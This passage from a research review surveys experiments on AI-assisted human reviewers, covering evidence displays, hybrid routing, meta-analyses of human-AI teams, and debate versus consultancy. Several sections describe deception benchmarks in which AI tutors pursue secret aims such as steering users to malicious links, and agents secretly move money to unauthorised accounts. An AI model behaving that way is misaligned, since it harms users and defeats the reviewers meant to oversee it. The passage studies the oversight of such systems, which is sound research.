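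One group saw two full reports side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This is a simple form of debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. The group scored 64.9%, compared with 67.3% without help, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The opposed reports avoided the over-reliance that a single report caused, but they also lost its benefit when the AI was right. Si and colleagues had found a similar trade-off. When reviewers saw explanations for both sides, their accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT had misjudged but fell from 87% to 73% on those it had judged correctly. Reviewers mostly chose whichever side sounded more convincing, and ChatGPT could invent convincing support for a false claim. In one case, it wrote that a baseball manager ranked third in all-time wins in one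 explanation and fifth in the other.

This was a weak test of debate. Google DeepMind had not trained its AI to argue both sides, and the two reports had twice as much text as the next longest display, so reviewers may have stopped reading. Jain and colleagues also note that earlier debate experiments found benefits mainly when the AI had information the judge lacked.

### Reviewers say they value evidence

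More recently, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims each, along with an AI's verdict on each claim, its confidence and two evidence documents they could click to open. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants in every condition most often named the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right.

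The information people find useful may not be what makes them accurate. Evidence can also draw their attention away from the AI's answer. In a trial run by Warren and colleagues, participants with unlimited time to judge whether claims were true often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and asked people to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

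*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance. This finding rests on a different comparison from the Google DeepMind result, with which it seems to conflict. The participants without explanations still saw the AI's verdict and confidence, so the experiment could not detect over-reliance caused by the verdict itself.

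Putting the evidence on the same page probably matters too. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier question-answering experiment in which participants opened any of the linked sources only 22–28% of the time. In the Google DeepMind study, the quotations were already on the screen.

### How firm is the benefit of evidence?

The gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur in 2.3% of experiments if evidence had no effect. But the researchers compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, which gave them nine chances to find a difference by luck. The Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment that Si and colleagues used in their study, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. It would raise this one to about 0.21, which is not statistically significant.

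The experiment supports the claim that verdicts with reasoning mislead reviewers when the AI is wrong more strongly than the claim that evidence improves their overall accuracy. The p-value for the harm was below 0.001 both with and without the confidence score, and the harm remains significant after the same correction. The correction may be too strict for the evidence result, since Si and colleagues had already found that sources helped without causing the same over-reliance. Evidence also did significantly better than the opposed reports and the verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the other displays.

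The results were less encouraging when Jain and colleagues tested new reviewers and offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to those who judged at least 80% of their sentences correctly. Unassisted reviewers scored 68.9% and those shown evidence scored 72.4%, a difference that was not significant. The assisted group was also tested a week after the unassisted one, which makes this comparison less reliable too. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the full report. It did seem to help unassisted reviewers on the sentences that the AI misjudged, where their accuracy rose from 61% to 67%. Reviewers may therefore be able to get some of the benefit of evidence simply by trying harder.

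The study reports accuracy but not separate hit and false-alarm rates, so it does not show whether reviewers with evidence caught more false sentences or wrongly rejected fewer true ones. It also scored "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so evidence could have raised accuracy partly by making reviewers more willing to choose true or false.

### From 89.3% to 91.3%

The ten groups had produced too few verdicts per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the researchers repeated the evidence condition with 264 people, who gave about six verdicts per sentence. Individuals scored 75.1% on the 280 uncertain sentences, and the majority vote scored 84.5%. Using this panel instead of the unassisted one raised hybridized accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. The new panel was 13 points more accurate than the unassisted one, which corresponds to about 37 more correct verdicts among the 1,918.

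The 2-point rise is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but it does not isolate the effect of evidence. The unassisted verdicts came from the first wave, and many reviewers had more experience by the time of the new assisted round, which the researchers opened to people from all the earlier experiments. They limited the number of votes per sentence to make the panels comparable, but they could not remove the difference in experience.

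Reviewers also worked more slowly in the assisted round, at about 15 sentences an hour compared with 25 in the first wave. Some of that difference arose because the assisted round left out the sentences on which the AI was most confident. Still, all forms of assistance increased the time reviewers spent on each sentence. For the same money, a developer could collect more unassisted verdicts, and larger panels are usually more accurate.

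A later unassisted round shows how much reviewers' experience could matter. Hybridization with those reviewers' majority vote reached 90.3%, only one point below the result with evidence. That round also had fewer votes per sentence (about 3.6), which probably lowered the result.

The ten-group experiment gives a fairer estimate of how much evidence helped, because its groups worked at the same time. In that experiment, evidence raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences by 6 points. That is about 17 sentences, or 0.9 points of total accuracy. This suggests that less than half of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% came from evidence, although evidence could affect a majority vote differently than it affects individuals.

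The case for hybridization does not depend on this estimate. The AI combined with an unassisted panel beat the AI alone in both waves where they were compared, by 1.6 points in the first and 2.6 in the second.

### The third wave

The researchers then ran four conditions at the same time on all 1,918 sentences, with an average of 471 people in each. Unassisted individuals scored 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, evidence no longer helped significantly, and the full report with confidence made results worse.

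| Third wave | Individuals on the 280 | Majority vote on the 280 | Hybridized total, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 74.1% | About 78% | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | About 75.5% | About 80% | 90.5% |
| Full report without confidence | – | About 71% | 89.3% |
| Full report with confidence | 70.0% | About 69% | 88.9% |

The four-point loss when reviewers saw the full report and confidence was significant (p = 0.004) and would remain so after correction for three comparisons. Showing evidence improved the hybridized total by only 0.2 points, or about four sentences. (Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published totals.)

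The full report also removed the benefit of majority voting. Among unassisted reviewers, voting raised accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74% to about 78%, because different people made different mistakes. When reviewers saw the full report and confidence, voting brought no improvement, probably because people who read the same mistaken argument tend to make the same mistake. This loss would not show up in an experiment that measured only individual accuracy.

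Across all the sentences, assisted reviewers still did better than unassisted ones, but no better than the AI alone. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since the AI was right on most of those sentences and following it usually helped.

### What practice may have changed

Jain and colleagues conclude that the benefit of assistance changes as reviewers improve. That is plausible, but the experiment did not assign reviewers to different amounts of practice. The better reviewers may have been more likely to return. Reviewers had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. In the third wave they judged only about 13 sentences an hour, so they may have been taking more care.

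Some unassisted reviewers could also have learned from the AI, because the researchers used the same sentences throughout and allowed people to take part in several experiments. A person might have seen the AI's evidence for a sentence in one experiment and judged the same sentence without help in another. This would raise the unassisted score and make the benefit of evidence look smaller.

It is also uncertain how much majority votes improved. The first-wave vote is 80.6% in the main text but 84.7% in the appendix, and the third-wave vote was 85.8%. Practice may therefore have improved majority votes by about 5 points or by only about 1, even though individuals improved by nearly 8.

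An earlier Google DeepMind study, *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023), supports the idea that reviewers learn from assistance. People with relevant education looked for problems in answers about climate change, some with the help of critiques by GPT-4. Reviewers who had used such critiques in previous studies but now worked without them reported more problems than reviewers who had never seen any, but fewer than reviewers who were given critiques. They may have learned what to look for or become more willing to report problems.

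Bulian and colleagues also wrote 30 faulty examples to test whether the critiques exposed real problems. At least two of three reviewers detected the problem in 77% of the examples with critiques and 60% without, a difference of about five examples. The critiques therefore seem to have helped beyond what people had learned, though the test was small and used a 2023 model.

Training with an AI can also make its assistance more useful. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) tested a predictive AI in cancer diagnosis. Help from the AI during the task raised accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5% among people who had trained without it, and from 71.0% to 81.3% among people who had trained with it. But for those who had trained without it, accuracy rose because they raised fewer false alarms, and they missed more cancers.

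These results make it important to separate skill at the task from experience with the assistant. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) discusses how to measure the effects of first and repeated use separately. If assistance does harm at first but becomes useful as people learn to handle it, they should train with it before making real decisions. If it helps at first but then loses its value, developers might offer it only on selected cases. In the Google DeepMind study, reviewers gained experience with both the task and the assistant between waves, so the data cannot show which kind of experience removed the benefit of evidence.

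## Do people and models together beat the better of the two?

A few of the experiments described so far meet the strict standard of complementarity, including Google DeepMind's hybrid and, in balancing comprehensiveness against false alarms, the contractors who used CriticGPT. Researchers have pooled hundreds of comparisons from many kinds of work to see how typical such results are, and found that on average the team does worse than its better member.

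### One scale for 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Their search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Those 74 papers reported 106 experiments and 370 usable comparisons. Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g:

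$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{team}} - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is an average score, $s$ is the standard deviation of participants' scores, and $J$ is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

On average, teams of people and models scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better partner alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). If reviewers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average team is about 6 points more accurate than people alone and 2 points less accurate than the better partner.

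The conversion from g to percentage points depends heavily on the experiment. Some of the studies tested people on 500 images and others on as few as 15, and short tests produce noisier scores. Suppose every reviewer has a true accuracy of 70%. Their scores would have a standard deviation of about 12 points on 15 images but only 2 points on 500. A 5-point gain would then give a g of about 0.4 in the short test and 2.4 in the long one. Real differences in ability make this contrast less extreme, but a larger g still doesn't always mean people found more errors.

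Results also varied a lot around the average. The team beat both partners in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks. The gain over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in that comparison, though not in the comparison with the better partner.

### Who is stronger alone

Team results varied most with whether the person or the model was better alone. The table gives results for both cases and for the kinds of task most relevant to finding flaws.

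| Group of results | Comparisons | Team against people alone | Team against the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| People stronger alone | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | +0.65 | −0.27 |
| Decisions with two options | 132 | +0.56 | −0.53 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.52 | +0.19 |

(Where people are stronger, the two effects should be identical, since people are then the better partner. They differ here because of how the statistical model pools the results, and a separate analysis of those 121 comparisons gives +0.39 for both.)

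A stronger AI therefore helped people more but left the team further behind the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They classified photographs of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI.

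Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. People got most of the available improvement on birds and none of it on reviews, which fits that explanation. But this compares different tasks, and the AI's mistakes may be more obvious in bird photographs.

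### What this implies for finding flaws

Judging whether an answer is sound or flawed is a decision with two options, and teams did especially badly against the better partner on decisions of this type. Writing a review is closer to what Vaccaro and colleagues call a creation task, which has an open-ended response. The CriticGPT result fits this distinction, since those contractors wrote reviews.

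The evidence on creation tasks is thin, however. The average gain was 0.19, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.48, so it could be zero, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. In one creation experiment, people who edited AI-written summaries produced slightly worse summaries (5.5 out of 7) than people who wrote their own (5.8).

In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, which is a form of hybridization. In one, an AI classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and left the rest to a person. The combination scored 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Three experiments are too few to show how well this approach usually works.

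The models are also old, since the search ended in June 2023. Many of the experiments used simple statistical models or had researchers play the part of the AI. Results seemed to improve over time, from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from 2023. Recchia and colleagues point out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect. It was reasonable to hope that newer models would work better in combination with people.

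### Generative AI and the effect of feedback

The evidence so far does not support that hope. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues applied much the same method to peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better partner alone by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). When the researchers removed outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically significant.

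The comparison with the better partner rests on only 54 experiments, which mix measures of speed, accuracy and creative quality. AI agents also did the screening, reading and data extraction. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from a different company found no wrong figures in its own sample of 30. These checks are reassuring but are not an independent audit. Teams with some division of labour did better against both standards, which strengthens the case for dividing the work, but this is a correlation across studies that may have differed in other ways.

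Poor experimental design might explain some of the shortfall. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers from the first meta-analysis. They found that the typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

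Teams that received feedback scored +0.12 against the better partner, while those without it scored −0.17. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may help mainly when people can learn which ones to trust. Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative, since none of the experiments varied feedback deliberately and the +0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons. The pattern is consistent with the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which participants saw the correct answer after every question and beat the model.

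Reviewers rarely get such feedback in ordinary work, because nobody would need the review if the right answer were available. But developers could provide it in training by giving reviewers work with planted flaws and telling them afterwards what they missed.

### A test on nine sources

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, tests this more directly on recent AI. They assembled 1,886 items from nine sources to see whether Google DeepMind's success with hybridization would extend beyond fact-checking. Most items are questions to answer. The closest to error detection are 306 transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving someone, and the reviewer must say whether its behaviour is suspicious.

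The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI's 2025 generation. It answered each item 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. The human reviewers were 420 Prolific crowdworkers who had experience evaluating AI but didn't need expertise in the subjects. Each judged about 18 items, and the researchers used the majority vote of three people per item. The reviewers were only loosely "unassisted", because they could search the internet and use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively.

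Xu and colleagues dropped one source, SimpleQA Verified, because the AI already scored 98.3% on it. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 items to set the confidence thresholds and tested the result on the other 952.

| Source | Task | Items tested | People's vote | AI alone | Hybrid | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Factual questions for web search | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
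| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 89.4% |
| BIG-Bench | Reasoning puzzles | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
| Hidden Agenda | AI tutors with a secret aim | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
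| SHADE-Arena | AI agents that may commit sabotage | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Web of Lies | Assistants that may defend false answers | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| All | | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |

The best hybrid scored 0.4 points higher than the AI alone, a gain of four items out of 952. Three came from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond. The GPQA item is doubtful evidence of human skill, because the correct answer to every question in that set was the first option. People picked the first option 38% of the time there, compared with 21% on the other multiple-choice questions.

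### How high the ceiling is

A perfect router would choose the human answer whenever only the people were right. Of the 952 items, both the people and the AI were right on 390, only the AI on 266, only the people on 85, and neither on 211. All the accuracy figures therefore cover the same items, and the ceiling is the AI's accuracy plus the share that only people got right:

$$\frac{656}{952} + \frac{85}{952} = 68.9\% + 8.9\% \approx 77.8\%.$$

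The hybrid captured about 5% of the possible improvement. But the ceiling, the score of a router that always picks whichever judgment is correct, overstates how much people know. If one reviewer called every transcript suspicious and another called none suspicious, one of them would always be right, so that router would score 100% even though neither reviewer had detected anything.

SHADE-Arena has the most room for improvement in the table, 21.9 points, but much of it may come from lucky guesses. People were right on 14 of the 27 transcripts the AI got wrong, and coin tosses would be right on 13 or 14. For Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies together, people were right on 14 of the AI's 22 mistakes, which is better than chance, but the sample is very small.

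In another respect, the ceiling is too low, because it applies only to choosing between two existing answers. An assisted person might reach an answer that neither partner had alone. Xu and colleagues describe the 211 items that both partners got wrong as beyond any combination of the two. However, one of their forms of assistance later produced correct answers to two questions from Humanity's Last Exam that the AI and the unassisted vote had both got wrong.

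### Why confidence could not find the right items

Xu and colleagues had the AI give a confidence score for each answer and adjusted the scores to match its accuracy on the 40% of items set aside for this purpose. They then tried several rules for sending items to people. The simplest used the human answer when the AI's confidence was below a threshold, and others also used the people's confidence.

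| Who was right | Items | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 77% |
| Only the people | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

The AI was least confident about the items that people also got wrong. A low threshold therefore sends people many items they can't answer, and a higher one also sends them items that the AI would have answered correctly. The routing rule sent people only 9 of the 85 useful items. Even the best threshold, chosen with hindsight, would have raised total accuracy to only 69.5%.

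Hybridization also requires people to be more accurate than the AI on the items they receive, as the panel was in the Google DeepMind study. But on the 122 test items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people's majority vote was right on 43 and the AI was right on 46.

The AI's confidence was also a useful guide to its accuracy on the full benchmark but not on the deception tasks. A common measure called AUROC gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was about 0.8 on the full benchmark but about 0.5 on the deception tasks, which is no better than chance. Adjusting the scores cannot fix this, because the AI gave its right and wrong answers on those tasks much the same confidence.

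### Showing people two likely answers

The researchers also tried to make people more accurate on the items where the AI was unsure. From each source, they took the 10% of items on which the AI was least confident (20% for BIG-Bench). A separate group of 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers to these items, each with a short explanation. The results below are for individual answers on the 122 test items.

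| | All 122 | AI right (46) | AI wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Shown two likely answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Difference | +9.9 points | +17.4 points | +5.3 points |

Assisted individuals scored slightly higher than the AI's 37.7%. By majority vote, they got 47 items right and the AI got 46, which is little evidence that people and the AI together beat the better of the two. About two-thirds of the improvement came from items that the AI had answered correctly. The 5.3-point gain on the remaining items was not statistically significant, with an interval from −2.2 to 12.7. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the interval treats every answer as independent, although three people answered each question and each person answered several.

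Assistance also removed most of the benefit of voting, as the full report did in the Google DeepMind study. A majority vote raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% for unassisted people, but only from 38.3% to 38.5% for assisted people. Assistance therefore raised individual accuracy by about 10 percentage points and majority-vote accuracy by only about 3. A developer who already collects several verdicts per item would get the smaller gain.

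Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to over-reliance. When the AI's main answer was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were then right only 22% of the time, presumably by choosing the second suggestion when it was correct. People who rejected the suggestions were right 29% of the time. But accuracy on the AI's mistakes did not fall overall, so the average doesn't show that people would have done better without help.

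Assistance did hurt accuracy on some individual items. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence items from both parts of the data, the unassisted vote was right, but both AI suggestions and the assisted vote were wrong. Eight of these 15 were factual questions from FACTS Search. On 20 other items, the assisted vote was wrong even though one of the suggestions was correct. In some of these cases, people seem to have fixed on the first suggestion and overlooked the second.

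### Splitting questions into parts

The other form of assistance was meant to avoid over-reliance by giving people only part of the work. GPT-5-mini divided each question into smaller ones and answered them, with help from people where its confidence was below 80%. It then combined the answers into a final one. Questions had about nine parts on average, and people had to answer fewer than two of them.

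By majority vote, this method got 36 of the 122 items right, compared with 43 for unassisted people. It did best on questions that required several separate facts. On FACTS Search, it got 11 of 20 right, against 9 for unassisted people and 6 for the AI. It also raised the score on QuALITY from 6 to 10 out of 16, but this only matched the AI's score, because the AI answered nearly all the parts of those questions.

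On the 17 deception transcripts, the method got none right, while the unassisted vote got 9. In one, an AI tutor was trying to make a user click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, none of which covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the questions were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. Guessing would almost certainly have got some of the 17 right, so the method probably scored zero because its questions left out deception, not because people judged the transcripts badly.

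The method also failed on GPQA Diamond, where it got 1 of 12 questions right, while the unassisted vote got 6. These questions often required specialist knowledge and involved several interacting constraints. On some, the AI answered every part confidently, sent nothing to people and reached the wrong conclusion. The unassisted score may have been too high, because people favoured the first option, which was always correct. On logic puzzles, the AI sometimes translated each statement into symbols but left out the step of solving the puzzle.

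### What the test leaves open

Xu and colleagues planned for at least 1,500 items, enough to detect a gain as large as Google DeepMind's 1.6 points. Setting aside 40% of the data left them with fewer, and the gain they measured was only 0.4 points. They estimate the study's power at 5.4%, so it would detect a true gain of that size about one time in twenty, which is barely more often than a test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive when there is no effect. The experiment therefore can't establish whether the hybrid was really better than the AI.

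All the reviewers were lay people, and experts might have done much better on the science questions. The researchers also used only one model, which may have seen some of the public questions during training. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes for people to correct, but its confidence might be a better guide to where they are.

The kind of task may be a better guide than confidence to what to send to people. In Hidden Agenda, people tended to catch manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI tended to catch technical threats, such as suspicious links presented as educational resources. In FACTS Search, the questions that only people answered correctly needed a single search, and the AI was better at combining several facts. Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading the disagreements afterwards, often in small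 samples, so a router based on them would need testing on new items.

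## Do the gains survive on questions the reviewer cannot check?

A question can be hard for the reviewer but easy for the AI, or hard for both. Xu and colleagues gave assisted reviewers the items the AI was least sure about, most of which were hard for both. Experimenters can make a question hard for only the reviewer by hiding the source text, allowing too little time to read it, or choosing an unfamiliar subject. Most such experiments with human reviewers test debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

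In a full debate, two opposed advisers attack each other's arguments before a reviewer (the "judge" in these studies) picks an answer. Debate is based on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which the reviewer hears from one adviser, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

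### Reading questions with the story in view

The first results were negative. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested arguments by hired writers who had read long passages from QuALITY, mostly science-fiction stories. Each writer argued for one of two answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three supporting quotations. The bonus for persuading a reviewer of a wrong answer was five times the bonus for a right one.

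The reviewers were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question with the whole story on screen. On the largest group of questions, they were right 68% of the time with the story alone and 73% when they also saw the quotations chosen by both writers. Adding the writers' arguments did not improve accuracy further, with reviewers right 72% of the time.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither writer could answer the other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), ten writers added counter-arguments. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a line about the masters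 and suggested that they were probably bounty hunters. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that something is absent from a story, so a reviewer has to search the text or decide which writer to trust.

Sixteen reviewers, the better-performing half of an initial 32, had up to five minutes per judgement. Excluding abstentions, they were right 81% of the time with quotations alone and 78% with arguments and counter-arguments, not a significant difference. When the researchers changed the scoring so that reviewers should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, accuracy was 83% in both conditions.

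### Reading questions with the story hidden

Debate did better when reviewers could not see the story at all. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the advisers could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns as advisers and reviewers. Reviewers could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score.

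Reviewers chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 points, so the advantage is probably real but could be small. The debates were also shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the adviser and found no advantage for debate. Reviewers were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. The 2023 model debated poorly, and about a third of the material it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for people. It also lied poorly. When GPT-4 argued alone, reviewers were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% if it argued for the right one. The researchers suggest that catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie settled the question for reviewers, whereas they could never be quite sure that an honest GPT-4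 wasn't lying.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, and found a clearer result. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds and had the same total word limit as consultancy. Twenty-one trained reviewers gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, and were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Letting reviewers ask the advisers questions made no difference to accuracy in debates.

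| Reading experiment | What reviewers saw of the story | No help | Quotations only | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired writers, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | 68% | 73% | – | 72% |
| Hired writers, two turns | All of it, for 5 minutes | – | 81% | – | 78% |
| Human advisers, 2023 | Verified quotations | About 50% | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Verified quotations | About 50% | – | 80% | 78% |
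| GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | Verified quotations | 60% | – | 78% | 88% |

The accuracy figures for reviewers who had no help and could not see the story are less certain than the others. Khan and colleagues measured this accuracy in a separate test on 24 questions. Michael and colleagues did not measure it, but in 91% of debates the reviewer's initial probability was within five points of 50%. Some of those reviewers may have been able to guess more accurately than their probabilities implied.

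### Why the reading experiments disagree

The number of turns does not explain much, since a second turn made no difference in the Parrish experiments. Time is not a convincing explanation either. Most of the crowdworkers answered before their 90 seconds were up, and accuracy in pilot tests was almost the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds.

The choice of baseline matters more. Parrish and colleagues used quotations from both sides as their baseline, so they measured only what the arguments added. Khan and colleagues compared debate with no help at all, which means their 28-point gain includes whatever the quotations would have achieved alone. None of the hidden-story experiments gave human reviewers both sides' quotations without the arguments. In a survey of 16 of Khan's reviewers, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide. The negative and positive results could therefore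 both be right, with most of the help in each study coming from the quotations. This would also fit the Google DeepMind study, in which quoted evidence helped more than the AI's reasoning.

Hiding the story also leaves more room for improvement. One way to allow for this is to calculate how much of the gap between unassisted reviewers and people with full access to the text is closed by the help:

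$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{A_{\text{help}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy. Michael and colleagues estimate that people who had read the story would get about 92.5% of their questions right. Using that ceiling throughout, debate closed about 86% of the gap in the Khan study and 80% in the human debates, but only 15% in the single-turn experiment. The ceiling is uncertain and the questions differ, but extra room alone cannot explain such a large difference.

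A hidden story also makes an opponent more useful. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, nobody can convincingly rebut a true claim, and the opponent finds the passage that disproves a false one with probability $f$. If no rebuttal comes, the chance that the claim is true is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1-f)} = \frac{1}{2-f}.$$

A claim that starts out 50% likely to be true becomes about 91% likely if it goes unanswered by an opponent who finds the passage refuting a false claim 90% of the time. The figure is 67% if the opponent finds the passage half the time, and it stays at 50% if the opponent never does. A lone adviser defending a wrong answer has no reason to reveal the passage, so the reviewer has to draw it out by asking the right question. Failure to do so was the most common cause of mistakes in consultancies, contributing to 52% of them in the Michael study and 74% in the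 Khan study. In debates, the most common problem was that the adviser with the right answer had used the evidence badly (46% in the Michael study and 67% in the Khan study).

### How weak is the lone adviser?

Debate's advantage over consultancy depends on an adviser who is wrong half the time. If the adviser is right with probability $m$, the reviewer's accuracy is

$$m\,a_{\text{right}} + (1-m)\,a_{\text{wrong}},$$

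where $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are the reviewer's accuracies when the adviser argues for the right and the wrong answer. In the Michael study, human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived reviewers 40% of the time, so $a_{\text{wrong}}$ was 60%. If half of the sessions had an honest consultant, $a_{\text{right}}$ was about 88%. Consultancy would then match the 84% for debate if the consultant were right about 86% of the time.

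Real assistants are often right more than half the time, so consultancy understates the help they give. Michael and colleagues chose the 50% rate to represent a worst case for RLHF and to give both answers an equal chance, as in a debate. The comparison is fair for a developer who suspects deception, but less relevant to someone deciding whether to add a second adviser to a fairly reliable chatbot.

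### Contested claims

Reviewers often have strong opinions on public questions, whereas they start with none about fictional stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The researchers recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, argued from sources it could cite, and reviewers could ask questions during three rounds.

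Reviewers' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancy sessions. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both sceptics and reviewers with mainstream views. Consultancy raised the sceptics' accuracy by five points but lowered the mainstream reviewers' accuracy by more than seven, so debate had a clear advantage only among the mainstream reviewers.

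In the published breakdown, reviewers advised by a single consultant were right in 84% of sessions where it argued for the truth and 37% where it argued for the falsehood. If those rates held, a consultant that was right 70% of the time would have brought reviewers to 70% accuracy, the same as debate. Reviewers would also have reached 70% by simply copying that consultant's answers.

Debate improved people's confidence ratings compared with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Reviewers scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. They would have scored 0.25 by always answering 50%, so their confidence after consultancies was misleading.

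### Subjects the reviewer does not know

The most recent experiment used a much stronger model and gave reviewers nothing they could verify. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten developments in science and technology that few people know well. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aviation or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in turns of up to 100 words, and each person judged one debate.

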